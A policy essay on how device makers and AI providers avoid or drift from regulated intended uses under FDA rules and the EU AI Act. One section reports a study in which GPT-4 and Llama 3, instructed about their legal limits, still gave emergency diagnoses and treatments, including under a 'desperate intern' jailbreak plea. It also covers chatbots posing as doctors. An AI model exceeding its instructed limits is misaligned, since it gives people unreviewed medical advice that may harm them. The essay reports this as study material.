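A company avoids the most regulatory work if its product does not count as a medical device. WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, took the position that its Blood Pressure Insights feature, which gives wearers a daily estimate of their blood pressure, was not a device. The company relied on the exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software that Congress created in 2016.

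The FDA disagreed, arguing in a July 2025 warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with the diagnosis of high or low blood pressure, so the feature was a medical device even if WHOOP sold it for wellness. The FDA can infer intended use from a product's design as well as from the maker's words. It objected to a gauge that showed readings in green, yellow and orange, and to WHOOP's promise of "medical-grade health & performance insights". WHOOP's disclaimers did not outweigh this, and the agency had evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

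The FDA also denied that the risk was low. A falsely low reading might lead someone with hypertension to put off treatment and later have a stroke or heart attack. WHOOP still refused to disable the feature, Bloomberg Law reported that August in *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

The FDA's reasoning was close to a capability trigger, since it began with what the feature could do and gave little weight to WHOOP's stated purpose. Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, objects that by that logic a bathroom scale would be a medical device, because doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. Karow also criticizes WHOOP for selling the feature in its most expensive subscription tier alongside features that the FDA had cleared as medical devices. Customers could easily conclude that the blood pressure feature was medical too.

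On January 6, 2026, the FDA changed its policy. Its *General Wellness* (2026) lets a non-invasive product show blood pressure and still count as a wellness product if the maker intends the output solely for wellness. The maker must not claim medical-grade accuracy, refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, or guide treatment. Values that resemble clinical ones need validation. The FDA's examples of acceptable products include a wrist-worn band that reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure, which sounds very much like WHOOP's band.

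Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes this as a departure from the agency's position in mid-2025. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write that the new language "guts" the warning letter. They also find it unusual that the FDA made such large changes without seeking public comment.

WHOOP removed the "medical-grade" wording and adjusted the boundaries on its dial so that users would not mistake them for clinical categories, according to Karow and MedTech Dive. On June 17, 2026, the FDA closed the case with a short letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026). The agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements against the modified feature, but its decision does not cover later changes.

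WHOOP argued its case openly and the FDA changed its position, so the company is lawfully using a lenient rule. But the danger the agency described in 2025 depends on how accurate the estimates are, and deleting a phrase from a website does not make them more accurate. The validation requirement only partly addresses this, because the manufacturer can do the testing itself and the FDA does not intend to examine low-risk products that fit the policy.

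The new policy could also make products less helpful. When a reading falls outside a certain range, a wellness product is allowed to suggest that the user see a health professional, but it cannot describe the reading as abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people. A company that wants to avoid device regulation has a reason to withhold an explanation its customers need.

### Software that advises doctors

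Congress's exclusion for software that advises health professionals has had a similar effect. The exclusion comes from the same 2016 law, and FDA has issued guidance on how it interprets the criteria (*Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026).

In 2022, the FDA took the view that software was a medical device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Critics complained that developers had to "engineer artificial choice" into their products even when clinical guidelines pointed to one treatment, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). A developer could escape review by adding a second, worse option to the screen, without making the software any safer.

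The 2026 guidance removes much of that incentive. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency still regards such software as failing one of the legal criteria, so it could start enforcing the requirements later.

Whether software needs FDA review can also depend on how far ahead it predicts. Software that uses a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test to predict future heart problems can avoid review, but software that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA has a reasonable basis for the distinction, because a doctor in a hurry has less chance to question the result. But it has not specified how long the period must be, so a company could state a longer one to avoid review while expecting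 doctors to use the prediction in emergencies.

### The EU's self-assessed exemption

The EU's AI Act also lets companies make the first judgment about whether they are covered. Under Article 6(3), a provider whose system falls within one of the uses listed in Annex III can decide that it is not high-risk after all, if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

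- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a person's assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. This blocks the most obvious abuse. A company can't describe a program that scores job applicants as mere preparation for the recruiter's decision, because scoring applicants is profiling. A program that only summarizes applications is a harder case, because the company could plausibly call the summary preparatory. But if the summary omits an applicant's best qualification, the recruiter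 may reject that person without opening the full application.

A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before sale, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty, but Parliament and the Council kept it in the 2026 amendment. That seems right, because regulators would otherwise have no list of the companies that had exempted themselves. By contrast, an American company that decides its app is a wellness product does not have to notify the FDA.

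The AI Act also provides for fines if a provider misclassifies a system to avoid the high-risk requirements. An authority would have to establish the provider's purpose, and here too it is hard to tell gaming from an honest mistake. The high-risk duties have not started, so there is no record yet of how often providers claim the exemption wrongly.

### The strict route has recalls too

Defenders of the 510(k) route can point out that premarket approval does not prevent recalls either. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 devices that received FDA premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 68 of them (35%) had been subject to serious recalls, and 20 had class I recalls, according to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026).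 The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, while the main studies had typically followed patients for only six to nine months.

An earlier comparison seems even more favorable to 510(k). In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017 and accounted for how long each had been on sale.

| Probability within nine years | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
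|---|---|---|
| Any recall | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Class I recall | 0.9% | 5.8% |

About 97% of the recalled devices had come through 510(k), but so had 99% of all devices in the study. Critics who cite only the first figure make the route look worse than it is.

The comparison doesn't show that lighter review is safer. Devices go through premarket approval because they are dangerous when they fail, and the FDA more often requires studies of them after sale, so their faults are both more serious and easier to find. To learn how lighter review affects safety, researchers would need to compare similar devices that went through different routes, which is difficult because the FDA assigns routes by risk.

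The study by Mooghali and colleagues also contains some evidence that better testing helps. Class I recalls affected 33% of the devices whose main study had no control group, but only 6% of those whose main study compared several groups of patients at the same time. However, the first group may have included more devices that are hard to test, and most other features of the devices and their studies did not predict recalls.

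Sending every device through premarket approval would therefore be very expensive and would still miss many faults. It makes more sense to ask for more evidence where a maker has the most to gain from gaming classification. Lefkovich and Rothenberg suggest a public map of predicates and product codes, so the FDA could require something like a small clinical trial when a device differs sharply from its ancestors. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Both proposals would make a convenient predicate less valuable, but neither would apply to a product kept outside device regulation altogether by its maker.

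## How intended-use claims change after approval

A maker that describes its product honestly to the FDA may describe it differently to customers two years later. Even if its description stays the same, doctors may find other uses for the product, or the product's accuracy may change. People often call all three changes drift, but they have different causes, and neither a capability trigger nor one based on intended use and severity of harm responds well to all of them.

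Suppose a hospital uses stroke software that the FDA cleared only for moving urgent scans to the front of the line.

| Change | Example | Trigger: intended use | Trigger: capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim drift | The maker's website starts to promise that the software diagnoses stroke | Responds, if someone reads the website | Doesn't respond, because the software is the same |
| Off-label use | The website stays the same, but doctors stop looking closely at scans the software hasn't flagged | Responds only if there is evidence that the maker intended this | Never relied on the label, but gives no sign that the use has changed |
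| Performance drift | The hospital buys a new scanner, and the software starts to miss more strokes | Responds only if someone keeps measuring accuracy | Responds only if someone repeats the tests, and then to gains in ability, not losses |

### Marketing that goes beyond the clearance

Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared what device makers told the FDA with what they told buyers. They screened about 3,500 devices from the five months ending in March 2022, found public 510(k) summaries for 1,100, and kept the 119 that had a significant software component. They sorted these by whether the marketing matched the summary.

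| Group | Criteria | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Adherent | Marketing and summary agreed, whether both mentioned AI (44 devices) or neither did (52) | 96 (80.7%) |
| Contentious | Marketing hinted at AI with words such as "smart", but the summary did not mention it | 8 (6.7%) |
| Discrepant | Marketing claimed AI or used terms such as "machine learning", but AI appeared neither in the summary nor on the FDA's list of AI devices | 15 (12.6%) |

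The NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system, was one device whose advertising did not match its summary. The summary described it as measuring and displaying blood flow in the brain, and mentioned an algorithm only in passing. The advertisement promised "cutting-edge AI" that would identify brain illnesses.

That advertisement seems to have overstated the device's purpose as well as its technology, but the criteria concerned only the technology. A company can add the word "AI" to its website without changing what its product is for. The sorting was also rather subjective. "Algorithm" was one of the words that could make a device discrepant, and "predictive analytics" appears in the criteria for both the contentious and the discrepant group, so another team might have counted differently.

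Clark and colleagues checked each device once, so they could not tell whether a claim was added after clearance or had been there from the start. They may also have missed some of the boldest claims, since many companies showed their full marketing material only to buyers who asked for a demonstration. They collected no patient data and write that they did not mean to suggest the devices were unsafe. Their 12.6% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often public marketing and public summaries disagreed about AI, but not of how often claims change after clearance or how much harm results.

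The FDA's dispute with iRhythm, which makes a wearable heart-monitoring patch, shows more clearly why a claim can matter. According to the agency's warning letter, *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), the FDA had cleared the patch for long-term use on patients who were not in critical care, because its reports did not arrive fast enough for someone with a life-threatening heart rhythm. But the company was marketing it for "near real-time monitoring" and for "high-risk patients".

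The monitor stopped sending data after 100 patient-triggered events and 500 automatically detected ones, and the labeling did not tell doctors about this limit. Complaints about the problem included two deaths, and iRhythm had known of such complaints since at least 2019. The FDA did not claim that the marketing caused either death. But a patient with frequent dangerous rhythms would presumably reach the limit sooner and be at greater risk when the data stopped.

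iRhythm offered to delete "high-risk" and to write "near real time cardiac event monitoring" instead. The FDA replied that the new phrase still implied timely warnings for high-risk patients, so the company needed a new clearance. iRhythm announced the first of two related clearances in October 2024, according to Medical Device Network's *iRhythm secures 510(k) clearance for Zio device updates after FDA warning*, more than two years after the FDA's inspection.

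### Why doctors may do what makers may not advertise

A doctor can lawfully use any legally marketed device for any condition, but a maker must notify the FDA again, with supporting data, at least 90 days before marketing a cleared device for a substantially different use. Lipez (2023), in *United States v. Facteau*, explains that Congress wanted to keep unsafe devices off the market while leaving doctors free to treat patients as they think best. The distinction makes sense because a surgeon who tries a new use has examined the patient, but a maker who promotes that use to every surgeon has avoided a review.

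When a maker applies for 510(k) clearance, the FDA judges the device's intended use from the proposed labeling alone. Once the device is on the market, the agency can look at how the maker behaves.

The regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021) lets the FDA infer intent from a company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. Under the regulation, intended uses can also change after sales begin. But the 2021 revision added that the FDA will not conclude that a company intends an unapproved use solely because the company knows that health care providers use its authorized device that way.

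Some commenters wanted the FDA to consider only promotional claims. The agency refused, explaining in the Federal Register (2021) that companies could then escape review by saying nothing or by printing a false disclaimer. Its examples include synthetic marijuana labeled as potpourri, and balloons of laughing gas sold in the parking lot of a rock concert, where the setting made the intended use clear without a label.

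Protecting makers who merely know about off-label use lets a company profit for years from a use that nobody has reviewed, provided it doesn't encourage that use. In 2003, Endovascular Today described a stricter expectation, under which a maker that knew of off-label use had to seek approval for it or discourage it. But if knowledge alone counted as intent, makers would have a good reason to avoid finding out how doctors used their products.

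### Bile-duct stents in blood vessels

A biliary stent is a small tube that holds open a blocked bile duct. Doctors also put these stents in blood vessels, an off-label use for which the makers had no clearance. Medical Xpress (2008) reported on a study of problems with the stents between 2003 and 2006. Of 1,036 confirmed malfunctions, 81.2% occurred in off-label use, as did 87.9% of 561 adverse events. Thirteen patients died during off-label use.

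These figures are counts, not rates. If doctors put most of the stents in blood vessels, most of the failures would occur there even if every patient faced the same risk. The figures do show that stents placed in the bile duct, the only use the FDA had reviewed, accounted for a small share of the reported problems.

The FDA's recommendations for comparing these stents with older ones, first made in 1998, were restrictive because the FDA thought doctors were likely to use the stents in blood vessels, according to MedTech Dive. About a decade later, an FDA official quoted by MDedge described obvious promotion of off-label use on company websites. The agency met with the makers and told them to go through the regulatory process if they wanted approval for blood vessels. Applications to run clinical trials then rose to 13, from seven in 2006.

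A decade later, off-label use accounted for a much smaller share of the problem reports, though it did not disappear. The meeting worked fairly well, partly because the FDA could point to both the injuries and the off-label promotion, and partly because the makers could realistically seek approval.

### The Acclarent prosecution

Acclarent's sinus device, the Stratus, was a small balloon with tiny pores. In 2006 the FDA cleared it as a spacer to hold a sinus open after surgery and moisten it with saline. But as Lipez recounts, the company had designed it to release a steroid, Kenalog, over about two weeks, and had matched the pores to the steroid's thickness, so saline, which is much thinner, ran straight out.

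Acclarent planned to get its balloon device cleared for use with saline first and with the steroid Kenalog later. In 2007, the FDA refused to let the company add "other therapeutic agent" to the instructions and told it to submit a new application. The agency also halted a clinical study it considered too risky, and a later study stopped after reports of adverse events. Acclarent never applied for clearance with the steroid, but it began selling the device for that use in 2008. At a conference Acclarent sponsored, surgeons demonstrated the device with Kenalog, and one showed how quickly saline escaped.

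Acclarent's purpose hardly changed between 2005 and 2008, but its public claim did, so this was gaming before clearance as well as claim drift afterwards. A reviewer who had filled the balloon with saline might have noticed the mismatch, but reviewers judged the intended use by the proposed label. In this case, they would have learned more from examining what the device could do than from reading its stated use.

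In 2016 a jury convicted the former chief executive and head of sales of misdemeanors, and the court fined them $1 million and $500,000. Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Facteau* (2023) points out that the jury acquitted them of every charge that required intent to defraud or mislead. The foundation, which had filed a brief supporting the executives, argued that the rules unconstitutionally restrict speech. The appeals court rejected the free-speech defense in December 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following October, according to Law360's *High Court Denies Petition Filed By Executives Convicted Of Off-Label Marketing* (2024).

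Acclarent itself paid $18 million to settle civil claims, with no finding of liability. It had already taken the device off the market by the time it settled. According to the Justice Department's *Johnson & Johnson Subsidiary Acclarent Inc. Pays Government $18 Million*, a whistleblower started the civil case and received about $3.5 million.

### When users drift and nobody promotes it

Off-label use of an AI device may be harder to see than a stent in the wrong place. FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), an April letter to health care providers, warned about software that flags scans with a suspected blockage in a large artery of the brain. Information from actual use suggested that some providers did not know the software was meant only to sort scans by urgency.

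A doctor who takes the absence of a flag as a sign that the patient has not had a stroke may miss one, since the software cannot rule out a stroke and may not have been built to check every artery. The FDA did not accuse the makers of promoting this use, and the doctors may have come to trust the software more over time without realizing that they were departing from the label.

The agency repeated its advice in July 2023 and was working with the makers to inform providers. It had few stronger options because the label was already correct and the law protects doctors' freedom to use devices as they see fit. Oversight triggered by new capabilities would not have helped either, because the software's abilities had not changed. Hospitals were probably in the best position to act, since they can require a specialist to read every scan promptly.

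### How a cleared product grows

Makers can also widen a product's use openly. In *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market*, Yuba and Iwasaki (2023) looked at 69 AI products that detect disease in medical images or sort the images by urgency, and found that eight had returned to the FDA after an improvement. One was Transpara, which helps radiologists find breast cancer. It began with ordinary 2D mammograms and later expanded to tomosynthesis, which builds a 3D image of the breast.

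| Version | Cleared | What it added | How the maker tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | November 2018 | First version, for 2D images | 14 radiologists, with and without the software |
| 1.5 | December 2019 | Fujifilm's 2D machines | Software alone |
| 1.6 | March 2020 | 3D images | 18 radiologists, with and without the software |
| 1.7 | June 2021 | Fujifilm's 3D machines | Software alone |

The maker applied for version 1.6 while the FDA was still reviewing version 1.5. The studies with radiologists measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader will rate a randomly chosen scan with cancer as more suspicious than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the test of version 1.6, the software raised the radiologists' AUC from 0.833 to 0.863. A competing product, MammoScreen, made the same move to 3D images in 2021, and its maker also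 ran a new study with radiologists.

This is how re-review ought to work. The makers brought in doctors when the intended use grew, and tested the software alone when they only added another company's machine. It was also reasonably quick, averaging 348 days between one clearance and the next application. Predicate creep is less worrying here because the FDA examined the one large step separately.

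Yuba and Iwasaki could count only the makers that returned to the FDA for another review, because the maker decides first whether a change needs one. In September 2019, iRhythm adjusted the algorithm in its heart monitor and decided that the change would not significantly affect patients. The FDA learned the details after its inspection in 2022 and concluded that the company should have supplied clinical data and sought a new clearance.

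Software makes that decision more frequent and more important. *AI in imaging* (Hill, 2024) points out that a company can upgrade every copy of its software remotely, and that an upgrade can change the intended use. After an update, software that used to prompt a radiologist to look at a spot on a scan might find the spot and write a treatment plan without a radiologist.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

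Congress lets makers use a predetermined change control plan to avoid filing a new application for every update. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. The Congressional Research Service explains that an approved device can then change without a further submission if the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), plans are available for 510(k) clearance, De Novo and premarket approval, though some changes still need a new application.

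Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what the FDA recommends including. For the stroke software, a plan might look like this:

1. **The changes.** The maker will retrain the software on scans from two more brands of scanner.
2. **The method.** It will test each new version on scans that it has kept out of training, and release the version only if sensitivity stays at 90% or above on every brand.
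3. **The impact.** Retraining might improve results on the new scanners and worsen them on the old ones, so the maker will report results for each brand separately.

If a retrained version reached 93%, the maker could release it without waiting for the FDA. The plan would not cover a version that fell to 87% on one brand. It also would not cover a version that diagnosed stroke, because nothing in the plan tests whether doctors can safely rely on a diagnosis.

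Predetermined change control plans suit improvements that a maker can foresee. They offer less protection against changes nobody planned, such as a hospital's purchase of an unfamiliar scanner. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, May 2026) found that most makers of AI devices do not use them and described this as a "missed opportunity" to improve performance, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Some makers may not know two years ahead what they will want to change, and others may expect to make small updates without an application.

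### Detecting drift and correcting it

Claim drift should be the easiest kind of drift to detect, since much of the evidence is on public websites. A regulator could use software to compare each maker's site with its clearance summary and pass the doubtful cases to staff. That would help an agency which, as Clark and colleagues note, spends only about 10% of its resources on devices and radiological health. The software would not catch what a sales representative tells a surgeon in person. Regulators depend largely on company insiders to report such claims, which is a good argument for paying whistleblowers.

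Prosecution is too slow to be the main remedy. The convictions came eight years after Acclarent launched the Stratus, and the appeals took another eight. Such cases can also fail, as in 2016, when Abbott defeated a whistleblower suit over its marketing of biliary stents, MedTech Dive reports. The threat of prosecution probably deters some companies, but a warning letter or a meeting can change a label much sooner.

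Off-label use may be good medical care, so it calls for a gentler response than prosecution. Once a maker learns that such a use has become common, a law could require the maker to collect data on the results and share them with the regulator, without treating that knowledge as proof of intent. Makers might then try to learn less, so hospitals and insurers would also have to report unusual uses.

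To detect performance drift, someone has to keep comparing the software's answers with what happened to the patients. Little public evidence of this kind exists. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They found registered trials linked to 34 devices, and only three of those trials had a main measure that directly reflected patients' health, such as deaths or disability.

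They were not measuring drift, and a missing trial doesn't mean that a device has become less accurate. They also acknowledge that the FDA has unpublished monitoring data. But without a public baseline, a hospital that suspects its software is getting worse has little to compare it with. The FDA's ideas for monitoring generative devices after sale would be useful for ordinary AI devices too. A hospital could start more simply by having specialists recheck a random sample of unflagged scans every month and recording how many strokes the software missed.

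## Whether a general-purpose assistant can have an intended use

Stroke software has a stated use, so a regulator can at least tell when its maker or users depart from it. A general-purpose assistant may have no stated use to depart from. Its developer can say it isn't for diagnosis, but a man with chest pain can still describe his symptoms and receive a likely cause and a treatment plan. Either the assistant has no medical use, because its developer never claimed one, or it has a medical use that its developer denies.

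### Instructions that did not hold

In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested whether an instruction could keep a language model within the limits for unregulated software. They used the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. They began each test with a prompt, based on FDA guidance, stating that the model had no FDA authorization and so could support a health professional's judgment but not replace it. Giving a specific diagnosis or treatment would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

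The researchers then asked for advice on preventive care, and after that for help with one of five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they added a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each kind of request. The table shows how many responses broke the rules by giving advice like a medical device's.

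| Request | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency, with the intern's plea | 80% | 36% |

The researchers had intended the plea as a jailbreak, a trick to make a model break its rules, but the plain request worked more often. In four of its 25 answers on preventive care, Llama 3 began to give forbidden advice and then replaced the text with an apology, which suggests that a separate filter removed advice the instruction had failed to prevent.

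Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. But their examples include Llama 3 recommending aspirin for a stroke, which could make the stroke worse if bleeding caused it.

These results show that a model could be told its legal limits and still give the advice those limits ruled out. They are weak evidence about today's assistants, because both models are now more than two years old. An instruction typed into a public chat window is also a weak control, and a company building a medical product could add stronger ones. The results don't make either model a medical device in law, because that depends on what the maker intends.

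### Chatbots that call themselves doctors

Other companies and individuals can give a general-purpose model a medical purpose that its developer never claimed. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* (Chu, Modi and colleagues, 2025) reports a September 2024 search of OpenAI's GPT store, where anyone can publish a customized version of ChatGPT. The researchers found 1,055 health-related chatbots, of which 624 had a professional title such as "therapist" or "doctor" in their name or description. One, Doctor GPT, offered "potential diagnosis". None appeared on the lists of authorized AI devices that the researchers checked for the United States, the EU and Australia.

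A single chatbot accounted for about 55% of the more than 360,000 conversations. Its name, "Therapist • Psychologist (non-medical therapy)", presents it as a member of two professions but labels the therapy non-medical. The researchers also asked the ten most popular chatbots about their regulatory status. Two would not discuss it, and seven of the others replied that they didn't need approval, although a chatbot is not a very reliable source on its own legal position.

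Chu and colleagues studied the chatbots' names and descriptions, not the quality of their medical advice. They acknowledge that many of these chatbots may be useful and fall outside device law.

*Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) examines the advice itself in one extreme case. Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an Android app with an estimated 5 million downloads, opened with a warning that it was no substitute for professional medical advice. It then offered a GPT-4 "AI Doctor" that introduced itself as a specialist, such as a cardiologist. When a tester reported chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, the app suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise. Those symptoms could have meant a blood clot in the lung, which needs immediate care.

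The researchers report only three such conversations, so they cannot estimate how often the app gave bad advice. But they conclude that its claimed medical purpose makes it a medical device. An intended-use trigger covers this case fairly easily, because the company presented the product as a doctor. Enforcement is harder. The company was in Hong Kong, and Freyer and colleagues argue that the app stores failed in their own legal duty to keep unsafe medical apps from the public.

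### The general assistant in American law

A general assistant that nobody presents as a doctor is harder to classify, even though the FDA can look beyond the developer's claims. Weissman and colleagues explain that decision support for patients or caregivers counts as a device whatever advice it gives, so the exclusion for software that advises health professionals would not protect an assistant intended to advise patients. The developer's best defense is therefore that it doesn't intend the assistant to diagnose or treat anyone.

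For now, that defense seems to work. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's authority. It also cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models said they had used one for mental health. Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

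A developer almost certainly knows about medical use on that scale. The FDA protects makers who merely know about off-label use, but this protection concerns authorized devices used by health care providers. It doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that patients consult at home, so the agency might have more authority to act than it has used. But if widespread use were enough to prove intent, a general-purpose product could become a medical device simply because the public trusted it.

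### Whether the FDA has cleared generative AI

Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorized any device that uses generative AI. The Congressional Research Service found none as of June 2026. After the FDA published its discussion paper in August, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorized one. But UpDoc had announced in June that its diabetes software was the first FDA-cleared product of its kind with "patient-facing large language models". HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) links that announcement to clearance K253281.

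The clearance letter and summary from FDA (2025) describe something quite narrow. On December 23, 2025, the agency cleared UpDoc as a class II drug dose calculator for adults with type 2 diabetes. Its predicate was d-Nav, an earlier insulin calculator into which patients type their readings. UpDoc works roughly like this:

1. A clinician enters a treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose.
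2. The patient reports blood sugar, meals, doses taken and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking.
3. The software calculates the next dose from the clinician's plan. By default, it cannot change the dose by more than 20% at a time.
4. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

For this clearance, UpDoc tested the software, its security and its usability, but did no clinical testing. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires any changes under the product's change control plan to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose. Neither document mentions a language model or generative AI. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose.

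The FDA has therefore cleared a device that, by its maker's account, contains a language model, but its records for UpDoc do not show that it has authorized generative AI to make a medical decision. That is probably why the health department does not count UpDoc as a generative AI device, although the department did not give that reason in its reported statement. UpDoc's claim to be first is reasonable if any patient-facing language model counts, but its clearance is not a precedent for a chatbot that diagnoses disease.

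A language model can still cause harm when a calculator sets the dose by a fixed rule. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out that the main danger is now the model passing a wrong fact to the calculator, rather than inventing a dose. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the model records 150, the calculator will apply the rule correctly but may still recommend the wrong dose.

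UpDoc shows that a product containing a general-purpose model can have a real intended use if its design confines it to one task. A more open design makes this much harder. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes a hypothetical language model that helps family doctors look for lung cancer in chest X-rays. One doctor asks it to report signs of cancer, while another uses the same screen to ask it to rule out a different disease, a lung abscess.

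Onitiu and colleagues argue that such a prompt can introduce a new intended use. They want makers to define the intended use by working backward from the likely users, hazards and tasks. Calling the second doctor's request an intended use seems to go too far, because the maker may not have intended it. Still, a maker that lets doctors upload an X-ray and ask anything about it should expect questions about other diseases.

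### The EU's draft answer

The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on May 19, 2026, would treat an assistant sold for general use as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Regulators would judge consistency from the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, sales materials and technical documents. The Commission adds that high-risk uses count particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

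If a developer's terms forbid customers to use its assistant to select job applicants, but its advertisement shows a manager asking the assistant to pick the best of 50 applications, the advertisement overrides the exclusion. If the developer withdraws the advertisement and states the exclusion clearly everywhere, a manager who still uses the assistant to rank applicants is misusing it, even if the request is identical to the one in the advertisement. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that foreseeable misuse is not by itself part of the intended purpose.

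The draft seems to cover hiring and lending more directly than diagnosis. Medical AI is usually classed as high-risk through medical device law, and the European Commission notes that the AI Act does not bring additional products under that law. To be high-risk by that route, a general assistant would therefore have to qualify as a medical device, and the manufacturer's intended purpose is central to that decision too.

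None of this is settled, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation ran until July 23 and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

### When a customer changes the purpose

Article 25 of the AI Act deals with companies that obtain an AI system from someone else. According to the European Commission, a distributor, importer, customer or other third party can take on a provider's duties in three ways:

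- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A recruitment firm might use an assistant to build a tool that ranks job applicants, even though the assistant's developer has consistently excluded hiring from its intended uses. The firm would then become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a provider's duties. That seems fair, because the firm chose the use and would earn money from it. But the firm may know little about how the developer trained the model, which would make some of those duties hard to meet.

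The case of a manager who pastes five applications into an ordinary chat window is less clear. The manager has also put the assistant to a new purpose, but it would be strange to require a conformity assessment for an afternoon's work. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could distinguish occasional use from a change of purpose. They could also address the chatbots in OpenAI's store, since a hobbyist who made a "doctor" probably cannot carry out a provider's duties.

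The third rule applies only if the original system was not already high-risk. A developer that sells an assistant for every kind of work, with no exclusions, must therefore meet the duties. If the developer consistently excludes hiring, a customer who turns the assistant into a hiring tool becomes responsible instead.

### Agents that work together

A company might try to avoid high-risk status by dividing a task among several AI agents. One could collect job applications, a second could extract each person's qualifications, and a third could score them. The European Commission would treat the three as a single system if their combined purpose or joint output materially influenced a decision about an applicant. The first agent would then lose any exemption it might have qualified for on its own. A separate part that did not influence the decision, such as a program that booked interview rooms,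 could still be exempt.

Requiring a person to approve the result would not by itself change the classification either. The draft requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, so a provider can't take a system out of that category simply by adding it.

These rules work well when a company has designed the arrangement in advance, but they are harder to apply to a general agent that chooses its own tools. If a user asks the agent to fill a vacancy, it might send the applications to another company's scoring service. Nobody designed that combination, but under the draft, a provider should assess a system's intended use before sale. If the developer advertised the agent for all office work, the developer could be responsible for this use too. If the developer excluded hiring, responsibility might depend on whether the user's request counts as a change of purpose under Article 25.

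### Every possible use, or only the declared ones

The Commission's draft lies between two simpler readings of intended use. The table applies all three to hiring.

| Product | Every possible use counts | Only declared uses count | Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant sold for any task, with no exclusions | High-risk | Not high-risk, because nobody named hiring | High-risk |
| Assistant whose terms exclude hiring but whose advertisements show it | High-risk | Not high-risk if the terms prevail | High-risk |
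| Assistant that excludes hiring in all its materials | High-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| Hiring tool that a customer builds on that assistant | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk, with the customer as provider |

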